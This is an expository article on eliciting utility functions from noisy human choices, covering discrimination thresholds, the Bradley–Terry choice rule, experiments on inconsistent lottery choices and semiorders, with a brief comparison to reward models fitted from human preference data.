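# Optimising elicited utility functions when people cannot detect the differences

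## What is an elicited utility function, and what is a discrimination threshold?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An elicited utility function is an estimate of those numbers. To make one, someone asks the person to choose between options, or to say what an option is worth, and then finds numbers that would explain the answers. Economists do this to advise investors, and health economists do it to value treatments. AI researchers fit something very similar when they train systems on human judgements. In each case, a computer program can then search for the highest-scoring option.

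When two options are nearly equal in worth, a person's answer to such a question may change from one day to the next. The discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between options at which a person picks the better one with a set reliability. A fitted function has no such threshold, because it is a formula that ranks any two options, however close they are.

### Lotteries and expected utility

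In this literature, a lottery is a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each, such as a 75% chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 25% chance of one in Amsterdam. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a person's preferences fit this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Decision Theory* (2015), lists four conditions:

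- The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- The preferences do not run in circles (transitivity).
- If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them (independence).

The theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities summarise the pattern of the person's preferences and don't need to exist in the person's mind.

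A person's preferences determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as the same temperature has one number in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. In the encyclopedia's example, a person's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying these by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, which rank every lottery over the three cities in the same order. A difference of 0.02 between two options is therefore meaningful only once somebody has specified which outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1. It is then two hundredths of the difference in utility between those outcomes.

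Real people often break the independence condition. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in 1953. In one version, a person chooses between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 66% chance of $2,400, a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain money. Replacing the shared 66% chance of $2,400 with nothing in both options leaves a 34% chance of $2,400 against a 33% chance of $2,500, and many people then choose the $2,500. No utility function reproduces both choices. This pattern is stable and could persist even if people discriminated perfectly. Trouble telling options apart is a separate problem, which would affect even someone whose underlying preferences met all four conditions.

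### The standard gamble

The usual proof of the theorem includes a method for finding the numbers, which practitioners call the standard gamble. The analyst assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, the analyst offers the person a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, then varies the gamble's odds until the person has no preference.

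Suppose the questioner offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam. The person takes the gamble. When the chance of Cardiff is 50%, they choose Bangkok. The questioner tries 80%, then 70%, and eventually finds that the person is indifferent at 75%. Since Cardiff has a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0, the gamble then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, so Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

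The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in *Preferences and Utility*, explains why one number per outcome is enough. If a person's preferences obey the axioms, then for each outcome there is a single probability of getting the best outcome at which they switch from taking the sure outcome to gambling between the best and the worst. Any outcome can therefore be replaced by its equivalent gamble, which reduces a lottery of any complexity to one overall chance of the best outcome. For instance, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam is worth a 37.5% chance of Cardiff.

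Health economists ask the same question about illness. *Standard gamble* (2016), by the consultancy YHEC, describes a choice between, for example, ten years in some state of poor health and a gamble that brings either ten years of full health or immediate death. If the respondent is indifferent when the chance of survival is 75%, the health state has a utility of 0.75, and the ten years count as 7.5 years of full health. YHEC lists as weaknesses that respondents have to make sense of complex probabilities and that the method assumes they have no special liking for certainty. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) proposed a different series of questions that still works when people distort probabilities, but it requires a few more questions and somewhat more complicated lotteries.

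Another weakness is that the procedure steers the person towards the point where the two options are equally good, which is where they are least able to say which is better. The last few answers, which determine the recorded number, are therefore the least reliable.

### Fitting a function to many choices

In the other approach, the researcher collects many choices between pairs of lotteries, instead of searching for points of indifference, and finds the utility function that best accounts for all the choices. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, do this for amounts of money. They assume that utility rises with money and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the last, and they set utility to 0 at the bottom of the range and 1 at the top. Among such functions, with a cap on how steep they can be, they pick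 the one that makes the observed choices most probable.

Chen and Liu prove that a function made of straight segments, with corners only at the amounts that appeared in the lotteries, fits as well as any other. The fitted function therefore gives a value for every amount in the range, including amounts the person never saw. They then use it to choose an investment portfolio, which is the optimisation step.

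Some current methods make no allowance for mistakes. The *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026), which also works from pairs of lotteries, explicitly assumes that the person's responses contain no error. Methods of this family start with a set of candidate functions and use each answer to shrink it. This is efficient if the person makes no mistakes, but one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true function. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time.

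### The noisy choice rule

Chen and Liu put the slips into the model. Each lottery has its expected utility, and at the moment of choosing the person acts on that figure plus a random error, which may come from a wandering mind, a passing mood or a misread question. The person takes whichever lottery has the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the chance of choosing lottery X over lottery Y works out as

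P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is the expected utility of X minus that of Y, and σ is the noise scale, the spread of the error. As σ shrinks towards zero the person stops making mistakes. As it grows, every choice approaches a coin toss, whatever the person's real preferences are. The Gumbel assumption is partly a convenience. Chen and Liu defend it as an approximation to the normal distribution that allows for a little more erratic behaviour.

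*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on the strengths of players and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Statisticians usually call it the Bradley–Terry model, and economists call it the binary logit.

Only the ratio Δ/σ enters the formula. Doubling every utility and σ leaves every predicted choice the same, so choices alone don't determine the size of either the utilities or the noise. Fixing the endpoints at 0 and 1 sets the scale, and σ becomes a fraction of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. Its value therefore depends on which outcomes are the endpoints. If the worst outcome changes from losing $100 to dying, the same noise in the same person's judgement corresponds to a much smaller σ.

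### The 75% threshold

The threshold follows from the rule in a couple of steps. Set the probability to 0.75. Then 1 + exp(−Δ/σ) must equal 4/3, so exp(−Δ/σ) is 1/3, and

Δ = σ ln 3 ≈ 1.1σ

| Difference in expected utility | Chance of choosing the better lottery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1σ | 52.5% |
| 0.5σ | 62% |
| 1.1σ | 75% |
| 2σ | 88% |
| 3σ | 95% |

The 75% criterion is a convention from the study of perception. With two options, guessing is right half the time, so 75% is midway between guessing and perfect accuracy. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, a study of the timing of eye movements, uses this criterion for two-option tasks. In *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026) define the just-noticeable difference, another name for the threshold, as the distance between the 50% and 75% points on the curve of a person's responses.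 In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether a test interval lasts longer than a standard of 500 milliseconds. The curve has the same logistic shape as the choice rule and reaches 75% at 576.9 milliseconds, so the threshold is 76.9 milliseconds. Other definitions exist, and they give different thresholds when the curve is lopsided. The threshold is also larger if the required accuracy is higher. Under the choice rule, 90% reliability requires a difference of about 2.2σ.

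If σ is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, the threshold is about 0.055. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, and a gamble's expected utility is its chance of Cardiff, so every gamble offering between roughly 69.5% and 80.5% is a near-tie with Bangkok (the difference is below the threshold). A questioner who stops as soon as the person hesitates could easily record Bangkok's utility as 0.71 or 0.79.

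### Gradual and sharp thresholds

Under the noisy choice rule, the person's choices move gradually towards 50–50 as the true difference shrinks, with no break at 75%. Below that level they still slightly favour the better option, so they still provide information about which option is better. With σ at 0.05 and a true difference of 0.01, the person picks the better lottery about 55% of the time. About 400 independent repetitions would be enough to distinguish this from coin tossing with reasonable confidence. If the difference were half as large, it would take about 1,600.

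With a sharp threshold, by contrast, a person prefers X to Y only if the utility of X exceeds that of Y by more than a fixed amount δ. Within δ, the person reports no noticeable difference. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) states this rule, which produces a pattern that theorists call a semiorder. The idea goes back to Luce (1956), whose *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* objected that standard theory requires people to discriminate utility perfectly. Someone who has to choose between options within δ might pick at random. The simulated choosers in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) do this, although they compare options one attribute at a time and choose at random if no attribute differs by more than 0.2. Under such a rule, repeating a near-tie 400 or even 400,000 times would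 not reveal which option is better.

Both accounts come from Luce's work. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, points out that Luce's 1956 theory gave rise to the work on just-noticeable differences, while his 1959 theory became the foundation of modern choice modelling, and offers a single model that covers both. If thresholds are gradual, a questioner can in principle measure small differences in utility by asking about the same pair repeatedly, but if thresholds are sharp, direct comparison of the two options cannot measure them at all.

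### The same rule in reward models

Companies that train language models use the noisy choice rule on a very large scale. People see two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Researchers then fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a score. They fit it so that the formula above, applied to the gap between two scores, predicts which response people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this the predominant approach. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

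The standard version omits σ because scores are measured in units of the noise, which leaves only the zero point to be chosen. A score gap of 1.1 is therefore at the 75% threshold, and a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a predicted split of 52.5 to 47.5.

Reward models are not utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. They usually score outputs rather than lotteries, so the data don't guarantee that a gamble's value equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. The judgements also tend to come from many people. Chen and Liu note that when the rule describes a population, the error term represents differences between individuals, so a 55–45 split may mean that everyone finds the responses hard to tell apart or that two groups firmly disagree. Evidence from reward models applies to elicited utility functions by analogy, and some of it applies better than the rest.

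Near-ties cause problems in both. Pukdee and colleagues identify the margin, roughly how lopsided the choices between two options are, as one of two factors that determine how much data a good fit needs, and near-ties have small margins by definition. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between language models and finds that removing a few votes can change the order at the top.

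The fitted function nevertheless gives every option a value, to as many decimal places as the computer keeps. Suppose it gives one lottery 0.7312 and another 0.7309. Even if those figures were exactly right, a person with a noise scale of 0.05 would choose the first only about 50.15% of the time. An optimiser that maximises the function will choose the first every time, however small the gap.

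## How finely can people tell lotteries apart?

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran an early laboratory test in 1951 and reported it in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*. They offered students and National Guardsmen small bets on poker dice many times, varying the prize. Someone who discriminated perfectly would refuse every bet below a certain prize and accept every bet above it. In practice, the share of bets accepted rose gradually with the prize. Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a person accepted half the time as that person's point of indifference.

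*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as early evidence that people contradict themselves more often when two gambles are closer together, a pattern psychologists already knew from judgements of brightness and line length.

### Consistency rates

In many later experiments, people answer the same question more than once and researchers count how often their answers agree. Chen and Liu take their average of 75–85% from earlier research, and direct measurements mostly fall in or near that range. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn ran two such experiments at the University of Warwick for *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024). The first reused questions from John Hey (2001), and the second reused questions from Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur (2012). They also quote the rates from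 both earlier studies.

| Experiment | Times each pair appeared | Agreement between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hey | 5 | 89.8% (adjacent sessions only) |
| Glöckner and Pachur | 2 | 79% |
| Spicer and colleagues, first experiment | 4 | 80.7% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second experiment | 12 | 76.0% |

If a person picks the better lottery with probability p, two independent answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the agreement rate generally differs from p. Random guessing gives 50% agreement, and a pair at the 75% discrimination threshold gives 62.5%. If every pair were equally hard, 80% agreement would mean the person picked the better lottery about 89% of the time.

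Every experiment mixes easy pairs with hard ones, so the average depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose and doesn't measure how finely people discriminate. It does show that a sizeable share of answers would change if the researchers asked again. Spicer and colleagues also tested whether the order of questions caused the inconsistency, by repeating some blocks in the same order and others in a different one. Keeping the same order made no difference.

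### Gaps in utility

If near-ties cause the switching, it should become more common as the difference in utility shrinks. Testing this requires estimating each person's utilities from other choices. Otherwise the test is circular, because a utility function fitted to the same choices will place two lotteries close together precisely when the person kept switching between them.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided the circularity in an experiment with 103 students in Zurich. Each student faced 57 different pairs of lotteries. Twenty pairs appeared once, and the researchers used those answers to fit a utility function for each student. The other 37 pairs appeared four times each, scattered among other questions, to measure consistency. All but three students switched at least once, but students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases, which works out at about 90% agreement between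 any two answers to the same pair.

The fitted utilities predicted which pairs students tended to answer inconsistently. Across the 37 pairs, the rank correlation between the average utility gap and average consistency was 0.71. The prediction was much weaker for individual students on individual pairs, where the gap accounted for only about 5% of the variation in consistency. Some weakness is unavoidable, since four answers give only a crude measure of consistency and 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a utility function. Still, a fitted function is a poor guide to which questions a given person will answer unreliably.

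An older experiment gives a rough sense of scale. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that each paid one of four equally likely amounts. They asked each question three times, spaced apart. In the three "easy" questions, one lottery paid more than twice as much as the other on average, and at most 3% of students gave differing answers to any one question. In the four "hard" questions, the average payoffs were within about 15% of each other, and between 39% and 51% of students gave differing answers to each.

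If students had tossed a coin for each answer, their answers would have differed 75% of the time, so many students still leaned one way on the hard questions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reused these questions in Zurich and added 30 new pairs of intermediate difficulty. Over four repetitions, students were inconsistent in 1.5% of easy cases, 16% of the new ones and 50% of the hard ones.

These percentages don't translate directly into a threshold in money, because people differ in how they feel about risk. Two lotteries with the same average payoff may seem almost equally good to one student and be an easy choice for another.

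### Obvious comparisons

Small differences in utility are sometimes easy to detect. Agranov and Ortoleva asked students to choose between 17 tokens for certain and a lottery paying 17 or 18 tokens with equal chances. A token was worth five cents, so the lottery was worth 2.5 cents more on average. Only 6% of students wavered, compared with 39% on a hard question where the options differed by 36 cents on average.

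In the first of these, one lottery dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good however the die falls and sometimes better, and the student only has to notice this. The hard question requires weighing a better chance of a large prize against a worse result if things go badly. Zurich students were similarly reliable when one lottery dominated, with only four of the 103 giving inconsistent answers.

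Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the noisy choice rule, in which the chance of a mistake depends only on the utility gap. They point to an alternative in which the person's attitude to risk varies randomly. A person may be more cautious on one day than another, but a dominant lottery is better at every level of caution, so this model predicts that they will always choose it.

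In elicitation, a single noise scale σ can't describe how well a person tells lotteries apart across all pairs. It will overstate the errors in obvious comparisons and may understate them in complicated ones. Someone who reliably spots an extra cent added to a gamble may be unable to choose between two very different gambles whose values are much further apart.

### Deliberate mixing

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that much of this switching is intentional rather than error. In their experiment, 90% of students switched at least once when repeats of a question were spaced apart. They then asked seven of the questions again, three times in a row, and told students in advance that they would do so. Attention and mood are unlikely to change within a few seconds, but 71% of students still gave differing answers to at least one question. In the earlier part of the experiment, 29% had paid one token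 at least once to let a simulated coin choose for them.

When the researchers asked why they had switched during the announced repetitions, 41 of 52 students gave answers that coders classed as deliberate. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." Switching also appeared in follow-up experiments with prizes of up to $45, where half of 26 students switched, and in choices about delayed payments and about sharing money with others.

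Under expected utility theory, people have no reason to do this. The researchers paid for only one randomly selected round, so people could not spread their risk across rounds by varying their answers. The expected utility of a coin flip between two lotteries is the average of theirs, so it can't exceed that of the better one. A person who pays for the flip therefore either violates the independence condition or values being spared the decision. If such mixing were common, someone fitting a utility function would mistake it for noise.

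Agranov and Ortoleva also report that differences in expected utility did little to explain switching once they had separated hard questions from easy ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a flaw in this argument. The lotteries in easy questions differed by at least 15 tokens in average payoff, and those in hard questions by at most 7.25. Separating hard questions from easy ones had therefore already sorted them by closeness, which left little for differences in expected utility to explain.

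They then tested the theory directly in Zurich. After the repeated choices, each student saw the 37 pairs again and could pick an urn of four balls, each ball standing for one lottery or the other. The urn could reproduce any split that four repeated answers could produce. Students chose a mixed urn in 945 cases (25%). If their earlier switching had been an attempt to mix, the urn's split should have matched the split in their repeated answers, but it did in only 15% of those cases.

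Exact agreement is a demanding test, because a student who wanted an even mix and chose at random with equal odds each time would pick each lottery twice in only 37.5% of cases. The results also fit random choice poorly. A student choosing this way would pick the same lottery all four times in 12.5% of cases, but in the 337 cases where students chose the evenly mixed urn, they had earlier picked the same lottery all four times in 54%.

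Two further experiments tested when people let a coin decide. In the first, 225 online participants saw each of the 37 pairs twice, once with every payoff halved, which should bring the two lotteries closer in utility. Free coin flips rose from 4.66% of choices to 5.48% when payoffs were halved, a small but statistically significant increase. This supports the idea that people delegate more when lotteries are closer in utility, but halving the payoffs also lowers the stakes, so people may have put less effort into deciding.

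The last experiment varied the price of the coin. Its 221 participants answered Agranov and Ortoleva's seven questions eight times, four times without a coin and four times with one that cost nothing, 10p, 30p or 50p. They took the free coin 11.9% of the time and a costly one 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for a flip. Their ordinary repeated answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases. The researchers found no reliable link between how often a person switched answers and how often they used the coin.

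Participants' explanations also differed from those in Los Angeles. Of those who noticed that questions were repeating, 84% said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who had not tried, 10 described some form of hedging and 12 said they had changed their minds.

The two groups of researchers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes want to mix when the opportunity is obvious, but add that announcing the repetitions may have prompted students to vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion depends on assuming that a person's tastes do not change between consecutive questions. For scattered, unannounced questions, which are closer to ordinary elicitation, the evidence favours error as the main cause of inconsistent answers. Deliberate mixing still matters in some settings outside the laboratory.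 Nadja Dwenger and colleagues (2018) studied German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of the same universities. They found that 14% submitted inconsistent rankings.

### Indifference and imprecise preferences

A person who is exactly indifferent between two lotteries has no reason to choose the same one every time. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) examined how much of people's switching between lotteries this could explain. They showed 308 participants in St Andrews and Bonn 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, and repeated each menu five times. Participants could also postpone a choice, which cost them 50 pence or cents if the computer later selected that menu for payment.

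The researchers counted every lottery that a person ever picked from a menu as one of that person's favourites from that menu. They then checked whether a stable ranking, with ties allowed, could explain all 75 of the person's decisions. It could for 80 people (26% of the sample). Of these, 34 needed no ties. The choices of the other 46 (15% of the sample) fitted a stable ranking only if the person was indifferent between at least two lotteries.

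This is weaker evidence of real indifference than it first appears, because random error on a near-tie produces the same pattern. Of the 80 people, 65 also passed the researchers' tests for random utility, in which preferences fluctuate from one occasion to the next. The method would also count a single mistaken choice as a tie if the resulting ranking was consistent.

Exact indifference also fails to explain other results. It should produce switching only at a precise point, but the Zurich students switched less and less as the gap widened. An indifferent person would not pay for a coin flip, yet 56 of the 221 participants in the last of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' experiments paid for one at least once. In Los Angeles, only one of the 52 students whose reasons the coders classified cited indifference.

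Preferences may also be imprecise, meaning that over some range of gambles the person has no settled view about which is better. Imprecision and random error both predict a band of uncertain choices around the point of indifference, but practice should affect them differently. Random errors should become rarer as people get used to the questions, while imprecision could persist.

Dohmen and Gerasimou let participants postpone decisions, which gives some evidence of how finely people can tell lotteries apart. Participants postponed only about 2% of their decisions, but the total stayed between 95 and 100 in every round, even as their other choices became more orderly. Dohmen and Gerasimou built one menu from another by halving the chance of every prize, so that under expected utility the gap between the two lotteries is half as large. Participants postponed the original choice 59 times (3.8%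 of the times they saw it) and the halved one 192 times (12.5%). Twenty people postponed the halved choice all five times they saw it.

The smaller gap is only one possible explanation for that increase. The halved lotteries also had awkward probabilities, such as 62.5% and 22.5%, and smaller average payoffs, so some people may have decided that working out an answer was not worth the effort.

Li Shi and colleagues (2024) instead let participants pay a small fee to choose between two lotteries or have a computer choose for free. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that 78% let the computer choose at least once. The procedure generated pairs close to each person's point of indifference, so someone with a slight but definite preference might reasonably have refused to pay the fee. The result therefore fits a slight preference, indifference or an imprecise preference equally well.

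Switching varies gradually with the utility gap between lotteries, which is evidence against exact indifference as a general explanation. The urn experiment also makes deliberate mixing less likely when questions are scattered. Error and imprecision are harder to tell apart. Persistent postponement suggests that imprecision affects a minority of people and choices, but no experiment here measures how much ordinary switching it causes.

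### Practice

Repetition makes people more consistent. In the first round of Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 34% of participants made 15 choices that could all be explained by a stable ranking without ties. In the last round, 57.5% did. The share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24% to 40%, and the share with circular preferences fell from 25% to 12%. Participants became more consistent without any feedback on how the lotteries had turned out.

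When participants had reversed a choice between the first and last rounds, the researchers asked which lottery they now preferred. Participants named the more recent choice 71% of the time and the earlier one 25.5% of the time. This suggests that many were working out their preferences as they went along.

Spicer and colleagues found that people's judgements about lotteries can become more consistent without getting better. In their first experiment, 155 people answered the same questions four times. Their answers became more consistent, but the share favouring the lottery with the higher average payoff fell, and the share that fitted each person's own estimated utility function did not reliably change. People increasingly chose the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. In the second experiment, 28 people answered each question 12 times over three days and increasingly favoured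 the lottery whose worst outcome was better.

The two studies' findings are compatible. Dohmen and Gerasimou checked whether any utility function could explain a person's choices, and someone following a simple rule can pass that check. In their experiment, a person who always picked the lottery with the lowest chance of winning nothing, and broke ties in a fixed way, would have produced a perfectly stable ranking. People may therefore become more consistent by settling on a shortcut as well as by discovering a preference.

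Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. Spicer and colleagues report that consistency generally rose over Hey's five sessions, although people varied a good deal. Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker (2006) found that 52 students making repeated choices moved towards expected utility when they saw each lottery played out, but not when they could only think about it. In contrast, Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt (2015) found that repetition alone reduced violations among 54 students.

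Answers from later rounds contain less noise, so the utility function fitted to them appears more precise. But that function may partly describe a rule the person adopted to get through the questionnaire, and it need not apply to decisions where they would think differently.

### Small probabilities

The lotteries in these experiments mostly used probabilities of 10% or more, but decisions about health and safety often involve much smaller ones. If utility runs from 0 for immediate death to 1 for full health, cutting a risk of death from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raises expected utility by 0.00009. With the illustrative noise scale of 0.05, the discrimination threshold is about 0.055, roughly 600 times that gain.

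People can still pick the smaller risk when they see both side by side and nothing else differs, because that is another case of dominance. They have more trouble putting a value on a reduction in risk. For tiny risks and modest payments, expected utility implies that a reduction ten times as large is worth nearly ten times as much. James Hammitt and John Graham (1999), in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection*, reviewed surveys that asked people what they would pay for such reductions. The stated amounts usually rose far less than in proportion to the reduction.

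When people cannot tell small risks apart, the fitted utility function depends heavily on which risks the questioner chooses. If someone would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the implied value of preventing a death is $500,000. If they would also pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, the implied value is $5 million, ten times as much.

In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar problem without asking for payment. They described a chemical plant to several groups of people and gave each a different chance of a fatal accident, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The groups' judgements of the danger hardly differed. People became more sensitive to the probability when the researchers supplied detailed comparisons with more familiar risks.

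Better presentation can also help when people are asked what they would pay to reduce a risk. Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) showed some survey respondents a large array of dots, a few of which marked the people at risk. The amounts these respondents said they would pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk reduction, while the amounts given by respondents who saw no visual aid did not. At least part of the insensitivity therefore comes from how people understand small numbers, and a questioner can reduce it without changing people's preferences.

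## Is a difference that nobody can detect part of what a person prefers?

A fitted function can be wrong about the order of two near-tied options only if the person prefers one of them, and economists and philosophers disagree about whether people do.

The economists' debate starts with Luce's coffee example, which Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) retell in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. Few people could tell an unsweetened cup of coffee from the same cup with one grain of sugar in it, or one grain from two, so a typical person seems indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference carries over from pair to pair, that person must be indifferent to how much sugar is in their coffee, which is false of almost everyone.

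### Semiorders

Luce dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. In his semiorders, a person is indifferent between two options whenever their utilities differ by no more than the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three options have utilities A = 0, B = 0.6 and C = 1.2. The person is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, because each gap is only 0.6. But the gap between A and C is 1.2, so the person prefers C to A.

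Luce also defined semiorders without mentioning utility. Nobody prefers an option to itself, and two further conditions hold:

- If a person prefers X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to anything that ties with Z.
- If a person prefers X to Y and Z to W, and Y ties with Z, they prefer X to W.

Luce proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences meet these conditions if and only if some utility function and threshold reproduce those preferences. A tie then means only that the two options are close in utility.

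### Ranking tied options through a third

A third option can reveal the order of two options that tie. If A and B tie, and C beats A but not B, then B must have a higher utility than A. C must also have a higher utility than B, because C beats A and B doesn't. Dziewulski (2016), in *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference*, gives the general rule that X ranks above Y if X either ties with something that beats Y or beats something that ties with Y.

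A third option above both A and B can show that B is above A only if its utility is more than 1, so that it beats A, but no more than 1.6, so that it doesn't beat B. That range is 0.6 wide, the same as the hidden difference. If B were only 0.01 above A, the range would run from 1 to 1.01. A third option below both could also show that B is above A, but its range would be just as narrow.

The scale also has to be long enough. In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) proves that comparisons with third options recover the whole utility order of a continuous range of options if the range spans more than two thresholds. If the options ran continuously from 0 to 1.2 thresholds, every option between 0.2 and 1 would tie with all the others, so no comparison could put them in order. The usual elicitation scale from 0 to 1 is probably long enough, since it spans about 18 thresholds with the illustrative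 noise scale of 0.05.

A bigger practical problem is that the method needs a sharp threshold, but the Zurich results point to a gradual one. With a gradual threshold, no third option will always beat A and never beat B, so the questioner would have to repeat questions anyway and might as well repeat the direct choice between A and B.

### The size of hidden differences

Semiorders also limit how large utility differences can be relative to one another. If we know only how someone ranks three outcomes, the utilities 1, 2 and 3 fit as well as 1, 2 and 300. A threshold rules out most such alternatives because they would change which options tie. Gilboa and Lapson (1995), in *Aggregation of Semi-Orders*, conclude that the utility function behind a semiorder is almost unique. For example, if X is between four and five thresholds above Y, and Y is between one and two thresholds above Z, then the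 gap between X and Y is larger than the gap between Y and Z.

The preferences leave utilities undetermined only at the scale of near-ties. In the example, B has to be within 1 of both A and C, so any utility for B from 0.2 to 1 would produce the same preferences. We know that B is above A, but the gap could be anywhere from a fifth of a threshold to a whole one.

Lotteries can help answer this, because a near-tie may be a diluted version of a clear preference. Suppose one coin toss pays C on heads, another pays A on heads, and both pay the same prize on tails. C's utility exceeds A's by 1.2, so the tosses differ in expected utility by only 0.6. A person with a threshold of 1 may therefore be unable to choose between the tosses despite clearly preferring C to A. This violates the independence condition, so Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, replaces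 it with a weaker one, under which mixing two options with a third can turn a preference into a tie but not the reverse.

A function fitted on the assumption of expected utility still ranks the first toss higher. That seems right here, and most people would agree once they noticed that the tails prizes were identical. The same reasoning applies to small risks of death. A reduction in risk that a person struggles to value is still the difference between living and dying, scaled down by a small probability.

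### A preference behind the threshold

Some economists hold that people have complete preferences, but that their limited ability to tell options apart hides them. Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, calls this the consumer's "true" preference and defines it as the one that would show if the threshold for noticing a difference were zero. On this view, one option in a near-tie is better unless the utilities are exactly equal, and a fitted function that reverses the order is wrong, though its error on any one pair is smaller than the threshold.

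Dziewulski's earlier paper applies the idea to supermarket purchases. Of 494 households, 396 made food purchases that no stable ranking could explain. For each of these households, Dziewulski calculated the smallest threshold that would make the purchases consistent. The median was about 7%, meaning that a household would reliably notice if its basket of goods grew by that much.

The calculation counts every inconsistency as a failure to tell baskets apart, so a household whose tastes changed during the study would appear to have a larger threshold. The later paper also proves that this kind of threshold is the inverse of a standard index of how efficiently a shopper spends money. Researchers therefore can't tell from the purchases alone whether a shopper wastes money or can't distinguish between baskets.

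Argenziano and Gilboa suggest a more direct reason to believe that people have preferences between options they can't tell apart. Someone who wants as little sugar as possible can't taste the difference between two cups with nearly the same amount, but would choose the one with less if they had a kitchen scale. Argenziano and Gilboa take no position on whether this reveals the person's real preference.

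The argument is convincing if the person cares about the amount of sugar, perhaps for health reasons, but a person who cares only about taste has no use for the scale. The same distinction applies to other near-ties. A small difference in the chance of death exists whether or not anyone can feel it, and people who want to avoid dying have a reason to prefer the smaller chance. It is much less clear that two experiences can differ in how pleasant they are if the person having them can't tell.

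### Ties with no preference behind them

A tie may also mean that the person has no view about which option is better. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe a person's preferences with two relations. One contains the rankings the person finds obvious, which contain no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. The other contains the choices they make when forced to choose, which cover every pair but may be inconsistent.

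Koida gives an example in which a tie seems to be of this sort. A person obviously prefers a sure payment to one that is a dollar smaller, but may be unable to choose between either payment and a gamble that could pay $50 less or $100 more. Suppose a gamble with equal chances of $50 and $200 ties with sure payments of $100, $101 and $102.

These preferences can't form a semiorder. The person prefers $102 to $101 and $101 to $100, and $100 ties with the gamble, so Luce's first condition requires them to prefer $102 to the gamble, but those two tie. Dziewulski's rule for ranking tied options also gives contradictory results. It ranks the gamble above $101, because the gamble ties with $102, which the person prefers to $101. It also ranks $101 above the gamble, because the person prefers $101 to $100, which ties with the gamble. Nishimura's method avoids the contradiction by inferring a preference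 only when no third option conflicts with it, so it leaves the gamble and $101 unranked.

The students in Los Angeles and Zurich chose reliably between dominated lotteries, which fits this pattern. Comparing options with a third is therefore safest when they all differ in the same way, such as in the amount of sugar, and can mislead when they differ in kind.

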